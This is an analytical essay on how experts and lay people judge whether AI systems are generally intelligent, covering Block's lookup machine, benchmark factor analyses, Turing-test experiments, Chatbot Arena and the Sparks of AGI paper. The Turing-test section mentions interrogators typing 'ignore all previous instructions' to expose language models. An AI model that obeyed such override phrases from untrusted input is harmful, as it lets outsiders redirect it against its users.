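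A system that engineers built from human writing is more likely to produce humanlike text without general intelligence, which lowers the likelihood ratio in favour of general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues therefore cannot apply the standard of evidence used for humans to machines unchanged. Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to convince him by itself, he said no, citing a famous thought experiment.

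### A machine that looks up its answers

The thought experiment comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which sets out the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance and still process information differently.

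His example is a machine that can converse for an hour. Two parties could type only a finite number of conversations in that time. Imagine that a team of programmers goes through all of them, keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible, and stores them in the machine. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next reply. When the judge answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three messages so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

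The machine would pass Turing's test because its programmers have stored conversations covering whatever the judge might say. If the judge makes a joke, changes the subject or asks about something he said ten minutes ago, some stored conversation matches the exchange so far and continues sensibly. But the machine only finds that conversation and copies the next reply from it, so any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

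Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly. In course reading for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he treats Turing's proposal as an influential definition of this kind. He also points out that ordinary descriptions of behaviour already assume something about its cause. The same motions could be throwing a ball or, with a different mental cause, a dance to get rid of ants.

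*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but rejects Block's explanation, arguing that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. One might compare the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. We need no theory of the suitor's brain to say that this is not his own declaration of love. But the woman listening may not be able to tell, and an observer may likewise be unable to tell from the machine's replies that it lacks intelligence.

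A more common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even if a conversation were only 300 words long and just two words made sense at each point, its lookup table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real system that converses well on whatever subject a judge chooses must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations.

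Maudlin calls this true but beside the point. He says that once we admit an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large it has to be is an open question, and language models show that it can be much smaller than the universe. But his argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

Block's machine is a strong objection to a definition of intelligence, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. It is a much weaker objection to treating conversation as evidence. Its table could not fit inside the universe, so an observer need not take it seriously as an explanation of why a chatbot talks so well. But she does need to consider shortcuts that could exist. The program that replayed human moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games was a look-up table small enough to build, because it had to cover only a few games. A language model's training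 data is tiny compared with Block's table, but it may still contain questions similar to most of those a visitor would think to ask. A model could then do well by adapting stored answers, with much less general ability than the conversation suggests.

People often describe this possibility by saying that models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. One reader of Leiter Reports makes this claim but concedes that most of what people do, even in science, is interpolation too. Another replies that the distinction is hard to apply. A language model represents text by so many numerical features that almost any new input lies outside the range of its examples in some respect, and nobody can say exactly what range a large part of the internet covers. It is more useful to identify which questions a system could answer with a particular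 shortcut, and then test it on questions that the shortcut could not answer.

### Fluent sentences and wider understanding

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen illustrates what he calls the broken inference with category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations between them. When a person says certain things about category theory, we can safely infer that she has what he calls "intuitive physics", a feel for the objects she is describing. She can recognise the same structure in a new setting, and she has some sense of what would be true if a property were added or removed. People hardly ever learn to say such things without acquiring these abilities, so what a person says is good evidence that she has them.

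He argues that the inference fails for language models because their makers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data. Making correct statements about category theory is such a task. Reworking a concept until it suits a new problem takes a long time, has no obvious scoring rule and leaves few examples to learn from. Training could therefore produce the statements with rather little of the ability that accompanies them in people. He finds image generators about as impressive as language models, but suspects that we are especially easy to mislead about text because we were already used to computers producing intricate pictures and had only seen people produce intricate prose.

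Behaviour can still be evidence, because an observer can test for the wider abilities directly. For example, she might remove one condition from a standard definition and ask the model which familiar theorems still hold. If it answers well for definitions that few people have ever altered, she has evidence for the understanding that the fluent sentences did not establish. Benson-Tilsen was writing about the models of 2023, and an observer could use questions like this to check how far his description still fits later models.

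He is reluctant to rest everything on such tests. He says we constantly rely on judgements we could not state precisely, such as whether a defendant meant to do what he did. He thinks he should be able to say "you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" without having to name a task they will fail. This is reasonable, but his claim about the AIs is still an expert impression, and a listener should weigh it the same way as an enthusiast's.

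### Inferring the cause from the success

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, says that people who infer general intelligence from success commit a logical fallacy. They reason that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test, that this system has passed it, and that it is therefore generally intelligent. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. The conclusion does not follow, because a system might pass the test without being generally intelligent. Roitblat's example is that we cannot tell who took some cookies from the fact that they are missing.

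One of his puzzles shows that a correct answer can reveal little about the method used to reach it. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut from a chequered board of 64 squares, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A cleverer solver would notice that the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since each domino covers one square of each colour, the task is impossible. Both solvers give the right answer, but only the second has an idea that applies immediately to a larger board and to many other tiling problems.

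Roitblat is plainly right that success does not deductively prove general intelligence, but it can still be evidence for it. As with an impression, the strength of that evidence depends on how probable the success would have been without general intelligence. Missing cookies, for example, are quite good evidence against a child if she is the only one who can reach the jar. Roitblat therefore goes too far when he says that benchmarks are of no value for inferring the cause of a correct answer.

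Giving both solvers a much larger version of his puzzle would make the inference stronger, because the one that tries every arrangement would soon run out of time. Roitblat calls for experiments that test whether a competence is general. He mentions that psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to know whether animals were using concepts or had only learned specific associations. Such experiments still rely on behaviour, but they use tasks on which the rival explanations predict different results.

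Roitblat's argument that people often do much of the work credited to a system is harder to answer. He describes a programmer who set out to solve Bongard problems, in which one has to say what feature six drawings share and another six lack. The programmer trained a network on a million images made from 24 kinds of shape and reduced the task to choosing which of two pictures matched one set of drawings. The network did passably well, but Roitblat thinks most of the intelligence was the programmer's. He makes a similar point about a study that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of doctors. The researchers had carefully refined the model's instructions, while doctors who used the same model wrote their own in a few minutes.

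Roitblat extends this argument to everything people contribute, including the number of layers in the network and the choice of training data. This extension seems less convincing, because evolution and teachers have done comparable work for every intelligent person. Human help matters more when someone has simplified the problem that the system appears to solve. If an expert spends a week learning how to phrase her questions, the answers that impress her may be partly due to her own skill.

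### When abilities are uneven

Even a success that really did come from the system doesn't show how much else it can do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should not expect machine abilities to come in the combinations we know from people. They call a typical human mind a "familiar intelligence" and AI a "strange intelligence", which may far outperform people on one task and then make a mistake on the next that almost no one would make.

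On one account, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. There are enormously many of both, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. Someone could weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally plausible weights would give a very different figure. On this account, a system is general to some degree and in some directions, and there is no definite point at which it becomes generally intelligent.

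Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. But they cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which indicate that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because optical illusions fool them.

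They apply the same reasoning to successes. Like Mitchell, they argue that a high test score may indicate wider abilities in a person but need not do so in a machine. So a single astonishing proof or absurd mistake shows little by itself about how general a system is. To judge that, an observer needs a varied sample of tasks and needs to know how well success on one predicts success on another.

In psychology, "general intelligence" can refer to a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a similar factor in language models, treating each model as one test-taker.

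He collected published scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five of a core set of benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination captured 90% of the variation, whereas it would have captured little more than a fifth if the five abilities were unrelated.

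This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. He reports that an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found a factor accounting for about 66% of the variation across 591 models. Abilities on these benchmarks therefore tend to go together more than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description might suggest. An expert who has seen a model do well at mathematics has some reason to expect it to do well at programming.

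The title refers to a decline in the factor. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from the year to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this to laboratories specialising their models in different ways. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% once models trained for extended reasoning appeared, but that figure is based on only four models. All these groups are too small to establish a trend.

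He also reports that once he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the method itself would produce an average of about −0.25, because all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, so a model's remaining scores must roughly cancel out once it is removed. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, such as competition mathematics and advanced science, are more informative. They hint at narrower groups of related abilities underneath the general one.

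A shared factor may reflect a common underlying ability, but it may also arise because the models learn from much of the same text and their makers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "achievement" because they found evidence of accumulated knowledge but little evidence of the flexible reasoning that psychologists call fluid intelligence.

The factor also describes only differences between models, so it does not show how much any of them can do. Adding a task that every model failed completely would not weaken the factor, because there would be no differences to explain. All five core benchmarks consist of written problems with known answers. A model that does well on one will probably do well on the other four, but this is weak evidence about whether it can learn an unfamiliar game, run a laboratory or notice that a question is not worth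 answering.

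## Lay judgements: conversation tests and preference votes

Most people who form an impression of an AI system know little about AI, and often little about the subject they ask about. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them and check their judgements against known facts, such as whether an answer was right or which of two strangers was a machine. These experiments show how often lay judges are wrong and what misleads them.

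### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his chatbot ELIZA in *ELIZA* (1966). The program searched each typed sentence for keywords. A keyword triggered a rule that split the sentence into parts, and a second rule put some of those parts into a ready-made reply. With its best-known set of rules, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. If a user typed "I am worried about my brother", a rule for sentences containing "I am" could keep the words that followed, change "my" to "your", and return "How long have you been worried about your brother?" The program needed no information about worry or brothers. When it found no keyword, it replied with a stock remark that would fit almost anything.

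IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes how users typed to ELIZA on an electric typewriter linked to a mainframe, and how some of them told it private things. According to an account by the chatbot developer Richard Wallace, reproduced on a Seton Hill University page, Weizenbaum mentioned to his secretary that he could read the logs of all the conversations, and she was outraged at the invasion of her privacy. This and similar incidents shocked Weizenbaum, who had not expected people to reveal personal information so easily to such a simple program. People now call the tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities the ELIZA effect.

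The story is second-hand, and it shows less than people often assume. The secretary may have been angry about her privacy, as she would have been if Weizenbaum had read her diary, without believing that the program understood her. To find out what people believe about a program, researchers have to ask them.

### Choosing the human

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, asked people to tell a machine from a person. They had released their first results a year earlier as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment.)

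In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages on a split screen with two witnesses at once, another participant and a machine. Both tried to persuade her that they were human. After five minutes, she chose which she thought was human and gave her reasons. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time.

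Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the persona set, they also told it to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that received only the basic instructions.

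| Machine witness | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen by Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human to the interrogators than the humans did. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Only the model's instructions, which are part of the harness, differed between the two conditions.

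The scores at the bottom of the table count most against treating the test as a measure of intelligence. Interrogators chose GPT-4o and ELIZA as the human about equally often, although GPT-4o could write computer programs and answer examination questions and ELIZA could do neither. Knowing only that someone had mistaken one of them for a person would therefore give no reason to think it was GPT-4o.

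Many of the interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One remarked that an AI would not be so rude. Their expectation was reasonable, because modern chatbots are helpful and polite.

Interrogators tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some could say only that one witness felt right. One of the more accurate reasons was that a witness did not know something an AI would have known. Knowing more could therefore count against a witness, whereas in a test of intelligence it should count in the witness's favour. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says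 that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

Jones and Bergen reply to the objection that the models won by superficial tricks. They argue that slang and typing errors alone could not have made a model seem more human than the real person it competed against. The argument has some force, because GPT-4.5 had to keep up a character through unscripted conversations, which ELIZA's rules could not have done. But the human witnesses had received no comparable coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could imitate a certain kind of person in conversation, and much weaker evidence about what else it could do.

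### Later and longer conversations

Interrogators might have identified the models if they had talked for longer than five minutes, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed limit of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before but still could not pick out the language models. They chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

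The test can also be run outside English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones, because models see much less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. The judges' final choices were right in 17 games, wrong in 16, and too unsure to count in the other three.

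Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass, since the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But with so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The judges' methods are more informative. They judged by language in about a third of their individual exchanges, mostly by looking for colloquial words, and in those exchanges they were wrong more often than right. The model could easily produce the colloquial Finnish that they took as a sign of a human. The judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

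The Finnish study also partly answers a doubt about the American one. Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so, since they needed a persona supplied by a researcher. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only a rule that kept its answers about as long as the human's.

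Judges do better in some other settings. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a preliminary test with spoken dialogues in which people were correct about 73% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot, and recognised the bots 60% of the time.

ELIZA's scores also give a rough idea of how often a system without general intelligence impresses people. In an earlier online test with a single witness, Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that ELIZA passed as human in 22% of games, slightly more than GPT-3.5. ELIZA passed in 22% of games again in their *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where judges also mistook a third of the real people for machines. Lay judges were therefore wrong about whether a 1960s program was human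 about a fifth of the time. They might be wrong more or less often about whether a system is generally intelligent, since these tests didn't ask them to judge that.

### From one answer to the next

People often see a chatbot answer a few questions and then have to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

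Participants revised their estimates in a way that would be quite sensible when judging a person. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise their estimates. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, should not change anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. They did generalise between questions that seemed related, and they were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one.

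A language model's success on one question is sometimes a poor guide to how it will do on a similar or easier one. In one example, Meta's Llama-2 worked out which position each football player held after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. In another example, the model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

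Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user would rely on the first model only for arithmetic. But if she sees the second model's successes, she may conclude that it can do all of mathematics and rely on it for single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

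They then tested eight models for this effect. They trained a small language model on the survey to predict what people would believe, then compared the predicted beliefs with each model's actual answers, without observing anyone using the models. The score ran from 0 to 1 and depended on how bad a mistake would be. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever she thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. For a user who needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, at 0.392.

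Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. But the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the score is scaled to each model's own mix of right and wrong answers, so GPT-4's lower error rate doesn't improve its score. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, although GPT-4 was the more capable model. This supports the worry that lay users can infer less from a few good answers when they come from a machine than when they come from a person.

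### Long explanations

A lay user who cannot check an answer may judge it by the explanation that comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works by giving 301 participants questions that a model had answered, along with its explanations, and asking how likely each answer was to be right. Some were multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others were trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

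The participants generally trusted the multiple-choice answers too much, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, so the models had useful information that their explanations left out.

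In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Some were long, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, some were short, with a median of 34, and others stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the likelihood ratio, longer explanations made a favourable impression more probable whether or not the answer was correct.

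When a model wrote in its explanation that it was not sure, participants trusted the answer less. In a simulation where the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, participants' judgements became noticeably more accurate. So part of the problem is how developers have models present their answers, and a more honest presentation could make lay impressions more reliable.

### Votes between anonymous models

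The largest collection of lay judgements comes from Chatbot Arena (Chiang et al., 2024), a public website now called LMArena. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes, so that their reputations don't affect her choice.

LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each model a number R, and on the scale that chess players use the numbers have this meaning:

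probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The ratings are the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests against each other, and a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64%. The ratings only compare models with one another, so some model would be at the top even if none of them had general intelligence.

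A developer can raise a rating by giving voters what they like. In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models and advertised a very high Arena rating for one of them. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the model that people could download. The experimental version's answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emoji. When the downloadable version entered the Arena, it ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to voters.

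*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) also counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the Arena in the period before the Llama 4 release. Publishing only the best of 27 results inflates the published rating even if the versions are equally good. If random variation in the votes typically moves a rating by 10 points, the luckiest of the 27 would, on average, appear about 20 points better than it is.

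LMArena tries to separate style from substance with a method called style control. It adds terms for differences in the two answers' length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, to the Bradley–Terry formula. LMArena estimates from the votes how much these features help an answer win, and the adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike. The experimental Llama 4 model ranked lower after this adjustment. The method can correct too much, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more useful content, or too little, because it does not adjust for a friendly tone.

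*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. This seems right about much of what people ask, but too sweeping, because voters can check some answers themselves. A voter who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it, and one who asks for a translation into her own language can judge its quality.

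People who form impressions outside the Arena lack even these safeguards. In a passage from *A Bear Case* that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Thane Ruthenis suspects that informal "vibe checks" of how smart a model feels are easy to game by giving the model a better personality. He guesses that this was the main reason people loved one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. He says he has been taken in too. Reports from Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, at first struck him as dense and intelligent, but the effect wore off after he decided that most of them were poor work.

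Ruthenis did not measure any of this. The persona experiment makes his suspicion more plausible, since a change of manner doubled the rate at which people took GPT-4.5 for a human. But those judges were deciding who seemed human rather than clever. The experiment on explanations is closer to his claim, because longer explanations made people think an answer was more likely to be correct.

### Changing standards

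An Arena voter compares one answer with another, whereas an observer who calls a system "generally intelligent" makes an absolute judgement against her own standard, which can change.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that voters became harder to satisfy over time. They analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet voters' preferences between models held steady during 2024, when the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that chose a winner.

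Higher expectations look like the best explanation for the rise, since better models were appearing every few months. People might also have begun to ask harder questions, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu found the same rise after allowing for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests, and also when they followed individual voters over time. They may still have missed some change in what people asked, because they identified voters by network address, which is imperfect, and the voting records do not include the text of the requests.

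Benson-Tilsen might see this as people making the missing update late, as they learn that fluent answers are easier to produce than they had thought. It might also be habituation, in which people stop being impressed without having learned anything. The votes don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a listener needs to know when an impression was formed, because an enthusiastic report from early 2023 and a lukewarm one from late 2024 could describe the same model.

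### Whether experts would do better

These results do not apply directly to experts, because Steyvers and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that most participants could not answer without help. After reading GPT-3.5's explanations, participants got 51% of them right, about the same as the model alone. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. A physicist would know that the answer is their velocity, so a long explanation of a wrong answer should not sway her.

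Subject knowledge helps less in telling whether a person or a machine wrote something. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts who tried to distinguish machine-written medical reports from human ones were right only about 60% of the time. But we can infer little from this about whether they could find a mistake in a report, which is what a patient would care about.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI helps people spot machines. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at it. In the later tests, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. The participants were students and online workers who reported their own level of knowledge. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell machines from humans.

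Knowing how language models behave may help judges. Interrogators in the five-minute games were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which exploit the way language models respond to text. The Finnish judges also did relatively well when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though the evidence for this was weak. Few interrogators in the American games tried such tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

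An expert who spends weeks with a system can ask questions whose answers she can check, and she can notice when its pleasant manner has stopped impressing her. These are advantages over someone with five minutes and no way to verify anything, but they do not guarantee a sound judgement. In one trial, even experienced programmers misjudged how AI tools had affected their own speed.

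## Experts who judged a system by using it

In March 2023, a team at Microsoft Research published a 154-page account of its experiments with GPT-4 and concluded that one could reasonably see the model as an early, incomplete form of AGI. The account includes many of the team's questions and the model's answers, so readers can see what impressed the researchers. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of NVIDIA both said that AGI had arrived, and pointed to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. They said little about what had convinced them, and most of the evidence about Astra comes from other people's tests.

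### The Microsoft team and its method

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) has 14 authors, all at Microsoft at the time. The first is Sébastien Bubeck, who works on the theory of machine learning, and the others include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. OpenAI gave them an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while it was still developing the model, but did not give them the full details of the training data. Despite their expertise in AI, they had to guess what the model had already seen, like any other user.

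For "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a Microsoft Research team tested GPT-4 on tasks they had invented and asked follow-up questions about its answers, an approach they considered closer to psychology than to machine learning. They preferred new tasks to benchmarks mainly because they had to assume that GPT-4 might have seen every existing benchmark or something similar, so a good score could reflect memorisation rather than learning. They also thought that benchmarks suited narrow systems better than a model that could write a play or hold a long conversation, since such work is hard to score automatically.

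"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

### A unicorn, nine eggs and a rhyming proof

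The team's best-known test was to ask GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in scientific documents. A TikZ program places circles, lines and other shapes at coordinates, so the model had to describe a unicorn as an arrangement of shapes without seeing the result. The drawing was crude but recognisable. The team repeated the request over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings became more detailed.

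GPT-4 might have copied its unicorn program from its training data. To check this, the team took the model's code, deleted the part that drew the horn, altered the rest, and asked the model to put the horn back. It added one in the right place. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because a model that had only memorised a unicorn program could have reproduced it, but would have had more trouble finding the head in an altered version without the horn.

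In another test, the team asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, resting the laptop on the eggs, standing the bottle on the laptop, and placing the nail on the bottle cap with its point upwards. ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier chatbot, proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and then putting the eggs on the nail.

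Probably nobody had written instructions for stacking exactly these objects, so GPT-4 had to combine what it had learned about their shapes and fragility. But a reader cannot tell from one printed answer how often the model would have succeeded. Testing it on a few dozen lists of objects, with the same judges rating each answer, would have been much more informative.

The team also asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line of the proof rhyming. The standard proof, which goes back to Euclid, starts by supposing that there is a complete, finite list of the primes. Multiplying them all together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. GPT-4 produced this argument in rhyming verse.

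The mathematics here is weak evidence of reasoning, because Euclid's proof appears in many books and web pages. The model did have to fit the argument to the rhymes itself without breaking the logic. That is an impressive use of language, but someone who remembered the test as "it proved a theorem" would credit the model with the wrong ability.

Judging a proof can also take more than a quick reading. Bubeck and colleagues call another of GPT-4's proofs correct although it leaves out the algebra at its hardest step. A reader who fills the gap does part of the mathematics herself and may give the model credit for it.

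### What the team admitted

The team described their approach as "somewhat subjective and informal" and accepted that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation, but defended it as a necessary first step. They also acknowledged that they had described what GPT-4 could do without explaining how or why.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" devotes much of a chapter to GPT-4's failures. The researchers asked the model for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, and it answered 88. When they asked it to show its working, it reached the correct answer, 92, and called 88 a typo. They also asked for a short poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, with both lines grammatical. The model wrote an ordinary first line that made no sense in reverse.

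Bubeck and colleagues blamed both mistakes on the model producing text one piece at a time, with no opportunity to plan ahead. This explanation fits the arithmetic mistake well, since writing out the steps fixed it. It is less certain for the poem, because the model may also have been confused about what reversing a sentence involves. They also listed long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, and a reliable sense of when it might be wrong among the things GPT-4 still lacked.

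### The critics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models, responded the day after the paper appeared. He called it a press release "masquerading as science". His most serious complaint was that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had revealed anything about GPT-4's architecture or training data. Other scientists therefore could not verify the paper's central claim, because they could not check whether the model had reasoned its way to an answer or its training data had contained something similar.

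He added a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had told him that OpenAI was starting to put users' experiments into its training data. If so, a question that was new when a user first asked it might not be new to later models. A later model that drew a good unicorn might have learned how from the Microsoft paper.

Outsiders also could not test the version the team had used. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further before releasing it, and Bubeck said in a talk that year that the unicorns got worse once OpenAI began training the model to be safer. Someone who got a poor drawing from the public model with the same request therefore could not conclude that the team had been wrong. The team's claim also lacked the support that successful replications would have given it.

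The researchers' employer, Microsoft, was another reason for caution, because it was a major investor in OpenAI and was already using GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing. The researchers may have been sincere, but a company is more likely to approve and promote a paper that makes its product look historic. If the team had less flattering results that it didn't report, readers could not have taken them into account.

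Marcus also argued that the claim was too loose to be proved wrong. If GPT-4 was an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI, he asked, why not a calculator, ELIZA or Siri? The comparison with a calculator is unfair, because a calculator does one kind of task and the team had shown GPT-4 coping with law, medicine, programming and much else. But he was right that the claim was too loose. The team reported that GPT-4 planned badly and could not keep learning from experience, though the definition they had adopted included both abilities. They took these failures to mean that the AGI was incomplete, and they never specified a failure that would have led them to withhold the label.

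### The best defence

The secrecy about GPT-4's training data, which Marcus thought fatal to the paper, is also the best reason for the team's method. Since nobody outside OpenAI knew what the model had seen, a high benchmark score would have been at least as hard to interpret as a good answer to a newly invented question. The team could also devise tests in response to the model's answers, as they did when they removed the unicorn's horn, a test no fixed benchmark would have included.

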